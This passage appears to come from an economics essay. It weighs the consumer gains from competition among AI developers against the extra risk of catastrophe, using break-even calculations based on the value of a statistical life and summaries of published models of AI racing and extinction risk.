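A US law would not bind a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States. Suppose one of Gan's three companies is foreign and keeps its old speed while the two American companies follow the common rule. By his formulas, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 39%, roughly half the reduction that a worldwide rule would achieve.

The foreign company's response could change that figure in either direction. In the model, a company with a lead of several years would have little reason to keep hurrying. A government that wanted military superiority might speed up instead. American delays could also slow foreign developers that learn from American models, though nobody outside those companies knows how much they depend on copying.

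The American lead limits how long a domestic delay can last without the US falling behind. In early December 2026, the best open Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on one index of general ability. A single 90-day wait could use up nearly all of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. But American companies may have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead could be longer.

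Foreign competition would also protect American buyers during a slowdown. If American developers stopped improving their models and tried to charge more, customers could switch to cheap Chinese ones. Congress could require foreign companies that sell in the United States to pass the same audits, but it couldn't easily control weights that people had already downloaded. A ban on foreign models would make the American rule harder to evade, but it would remove some of the cheapest alternatives to American AI. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could limit research in both countries and leave their companies free to compete on price, if each government could check that the other was complying.

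## How can lower prices be weighed against a risk of catastrophe?

A rule that slows AI research may cost buyers money and also make them less likely to die in a catastrophe. Economists compare the two effects by putting a dollar value on each, as US agencies routinely do when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. For AI, the benefit of lower prices is easier to estimate than the risk of catastrophe, though both are uncertain.

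### What is AI worth to its users?

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 1,900 American AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is an average value of $124.50 per user per month. For about 115 million users aged 18 to 64, that adds up to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year.

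The latest estimate of the surplus, from Nguyen's online tracker *What is generative AI worth?*, is slightly higher, at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the growth in those months came from new users. The first estimate, for 2024, was $97 billion, about fourteen times what OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the US that year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

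The offers were hypothetical, so nobody actually had to give up a chatbot. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so these figures are higher than a survey of willingness to pay would produce. The average depends heavily on a minority who value AI highly. Half of users would have given up AI for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count no value above $500, so they may underestimate the total. They also leave out harm to other people, and a survey of individuals probably misses much of what businesses gain.

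### How much of that comes from rivalry?

The $183 billion surplus is the value of having AI at all. People would still get much of it if one company sold every chatbot, so only the part that depends on competition should be weighed against the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured that part. Competition may account for between a tenth and a third of the fall in the prices businesses pay, but those shares can't simply be applied to the surplus, because three-quarters of the people surveyed had no paid subscription.

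As a rough starting point, it is reasonable to estimate that competition in AI is worth $100 billion a year to users. If a single seller charged every user $20 a month more than they pay now, users would lose at most $28 billion a year, since anyone who valued AI at less than the extra $20 could quit. A single seller might also improve its models more slowly. If users were always a year behind where they are today, they would lose about $67 billion a year, the difference between the estimates for July 2025 and July 2026. These losses add up to about $95 billion. The estimate leaves out businesses and attributes a whole year of progress to competition.

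Slower progress would probably hurt chatbot users more than higher prices would. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used people's votes between pairs of anonymous chatbot answers to estimate how much users gained from changes in chatbots between July 2024 and July 2025. The gain was worth $37 to $53 a month per user. For the average user, 61% of it came from more capable models and the rest from things like tone and formatting. As with falling prices, this split doesn't show how much of the progress was due to competition.

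### The break-even risk

In an example from the EPA, the US environmental regulator, 100,000 people are each willing to pay $100 to prevent, on average, one death among them in the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk, not the price of saving any particular person.

Competition is worth its danger to Americans, on this measure, if the extra risk it causes each year is below

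break-even risk = yearly gain / (population × value of a statistical life)

Suppose the gain is $100 billion a year, each life is valued at $10 million, and a catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans. The break-even risk is then about 1 in 34,000 a year. At that level, each person accepts a 1 in 34,000 chance of death in return for $294. This calculation counts only Americans. If the catastrophe killed one in a hundred of them, as a severe pandemic might, the break-even risk would be a hundred times higher, or 1 in 340.

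US agencies now use values higher than $10 million. The health department's central value is $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026). The transport department uses $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). The next table applies the health department's values to the full consumer surplus of $183 billion, a tenth of that amount and ten times that amount.

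| Yearly gain from competition | $6.6 million per life | $14.1 million per life | $21.5 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18.3 billion | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| $183 billion | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| $1.83 trillion | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 4,000 |

In the middle row, the benefit of competition already equals the full value of AI to its users. Even in the bottom row, the break-even risk is below 0.1% a year.

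Putting a price on lives remains controversial. The EPA has stopped doing so when it estimates the benefits of air-pollution rules. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises this decision as a break with established economics.

### Is faster growth worth a risk of extinction?

The surplus covers only what people get from AI today, and future AI could make them far richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his first model, each year of using a powerful AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Another year is worthwhile as long as

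u(c) / (u′(c) · c) ≤ g/δ

Here u(c) is a person's wellbeing at consumption c, and u′(c) is the wellbeing that a little more consumption adds. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the US it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption was about $40,000. The right side, the growth rate divided by the risk, is 10. Society should therefore use the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

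How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists describe with γ. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the rule falls to 5, and society shouldn't start in either case.

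Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI saves lives. Society decides once whether to gamble on an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve the yearly death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
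| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise the justified risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer lives justify much more risk because the gain is in years of life, which are also what extinction would take away.

These percentages are far above 1 in 34,000 because Jones compares having AI with never having it. Competition mainly affects when AI arrives and how carefully companies build it. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without AI, or if society can pause to work on safety.

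A race can also raise the risk of catastrophe so much that it outweighs the benefits of AI. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, adds two competing teams to Jones's first model. It sets γ to 1 and assumes the losing team receives 30% less consumption than the winner. In this model, closely matched teams use about three and a half times as much of the risky AI as would be best, and the chance of extinction rises from 33% to 75%. Expected wellbeing is then lower than if nobody had built the AI. If one team has a large enough lead, it can work at the best pace and still win.

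### How much is safety worth?

A later paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the arrival of AI as given. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year.

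Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Gilson (2026) notes in an article about this work that even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is more than the total current value of AI to its American users. Giving up some of the benefits of competition would be a small loss by comparison, if it reduced the risk as effectively as Jones assumes money could.

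In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was low or the spending did little to reduce it. The best amount is also zero in the main case if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. A risk can therefore be far above the break-even level and still not justify an expensive measure that barely reduces it.

### Objections to the calculation

The break-even formula depends on the extra risk from competition, which nobody can measure. If competition added a risk of 1 in 34,000 a year, the average wait for a catastrophe from it would be 34,000 years. Expert surveys cover the total risk from AI, and models of racing companies use assumed probabilities. Stanford GSB (2024) reported Jones's caution that his earlier results are neither predictions nor recommendations. In a response to the later paper, Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential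 Risk?”* acknowledges huge uncertainty about the inputs but argues that economists shouldn't abandon an important problem for lack of data.

A small assumed probability can also overwhelm everything else in the calculation. At $10 million each, 340 million lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If we assume that competition adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them, the expected loss is $3.4 trillion, 34 times the gain, and no finding about prices could change the conclusion. But someone else could assume the same chance that competition prevents such a catastrophe, perhaps by stopping one company from seizing power, and the two would cancel out. Neither assumption deserves much weight without a reason to believe it over the other.

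Delay also leads to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Under these assumptions, launching it increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

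Like Jones's percentages, Bostrom's 97% compares launching with never launching. When he assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. Even if superintelligence would end all deaths, about 5 million people, or 0.06% of the world's population, would die during a month's delay. In Gan's main example, racing companies refuse a month's delay unless it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than two percentage points, which is over thirty times that percentage. The harm from delay is therefore a good reason not to wait indefinitely, but it doesn't justify a race as fast as the one Gan assumes.

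The benefits of competition should still include lives saved sooner. If competition brought forward treatments that saved 10,000 Americans a year, those treatments would add $100 billion to the yearly gain and double the break-even risk to 1 in 17,000.

People also disagree about whether to count future generations. Bostrom argued in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, that extinction would destroy such a vast future that preventing it matters far more than speeding up technology. The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* rejects this argument. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that acting on this argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

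In Jones's 2025 paper, a modest concern for the future triples the value of what extinction would destroy and raises the best level of spending on safety from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. But concern for the future can also justify taking more risk. In his earlier model, if γ is 2 and AI brings both unlimited consumption and longer lives, weighting the future almost as heavily as the present raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

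### What each side needs to show

Even if a catastrophe is unlikely, competition could add enough risk to outweigh the benefit of lower prices. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over ten years, or about 0.1% a year, competition needs to cause only 3% of that danger to reach the break-even risk of 1 in 34,000. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible would have to argue that competition hardly affects it, or that competition prevents about as much harm as it causes.

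Someone who thinks the danger is large still has to show that a particular rule would reduce it. If AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone regardless of how many companies built it or how fast they worked, weakening competition would raise prices without reducing the danger. They would also have to explain why the rule needs to raise prices, since even a large danger doesn't justify price-fixing if a limit on research speed would work as well.

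The table below starts from the break-even risk of 1 in 34,000 and changes one input at a time. The extra risk that competition causes matters more than any of these inputs, but no reliable range exists for it.

| Input | Range | Break-even risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from competition | $10 billion to $1 trillion | 1 in 340,000 to 1 in 3,400 |
| Share of Americans killed in the catastrophe | 100% to 1% | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 340 |
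| Value of a statistical life | $21.5 million to $6.6 million | 1 in 73,000 to 1 in 22,000 |
| Weight given to future generations | Jones's modest weight to none | 1 in 102,000 to 1 in 34,000 |
| American lives that competition saves each year | None to 10,000 | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 17,000 |
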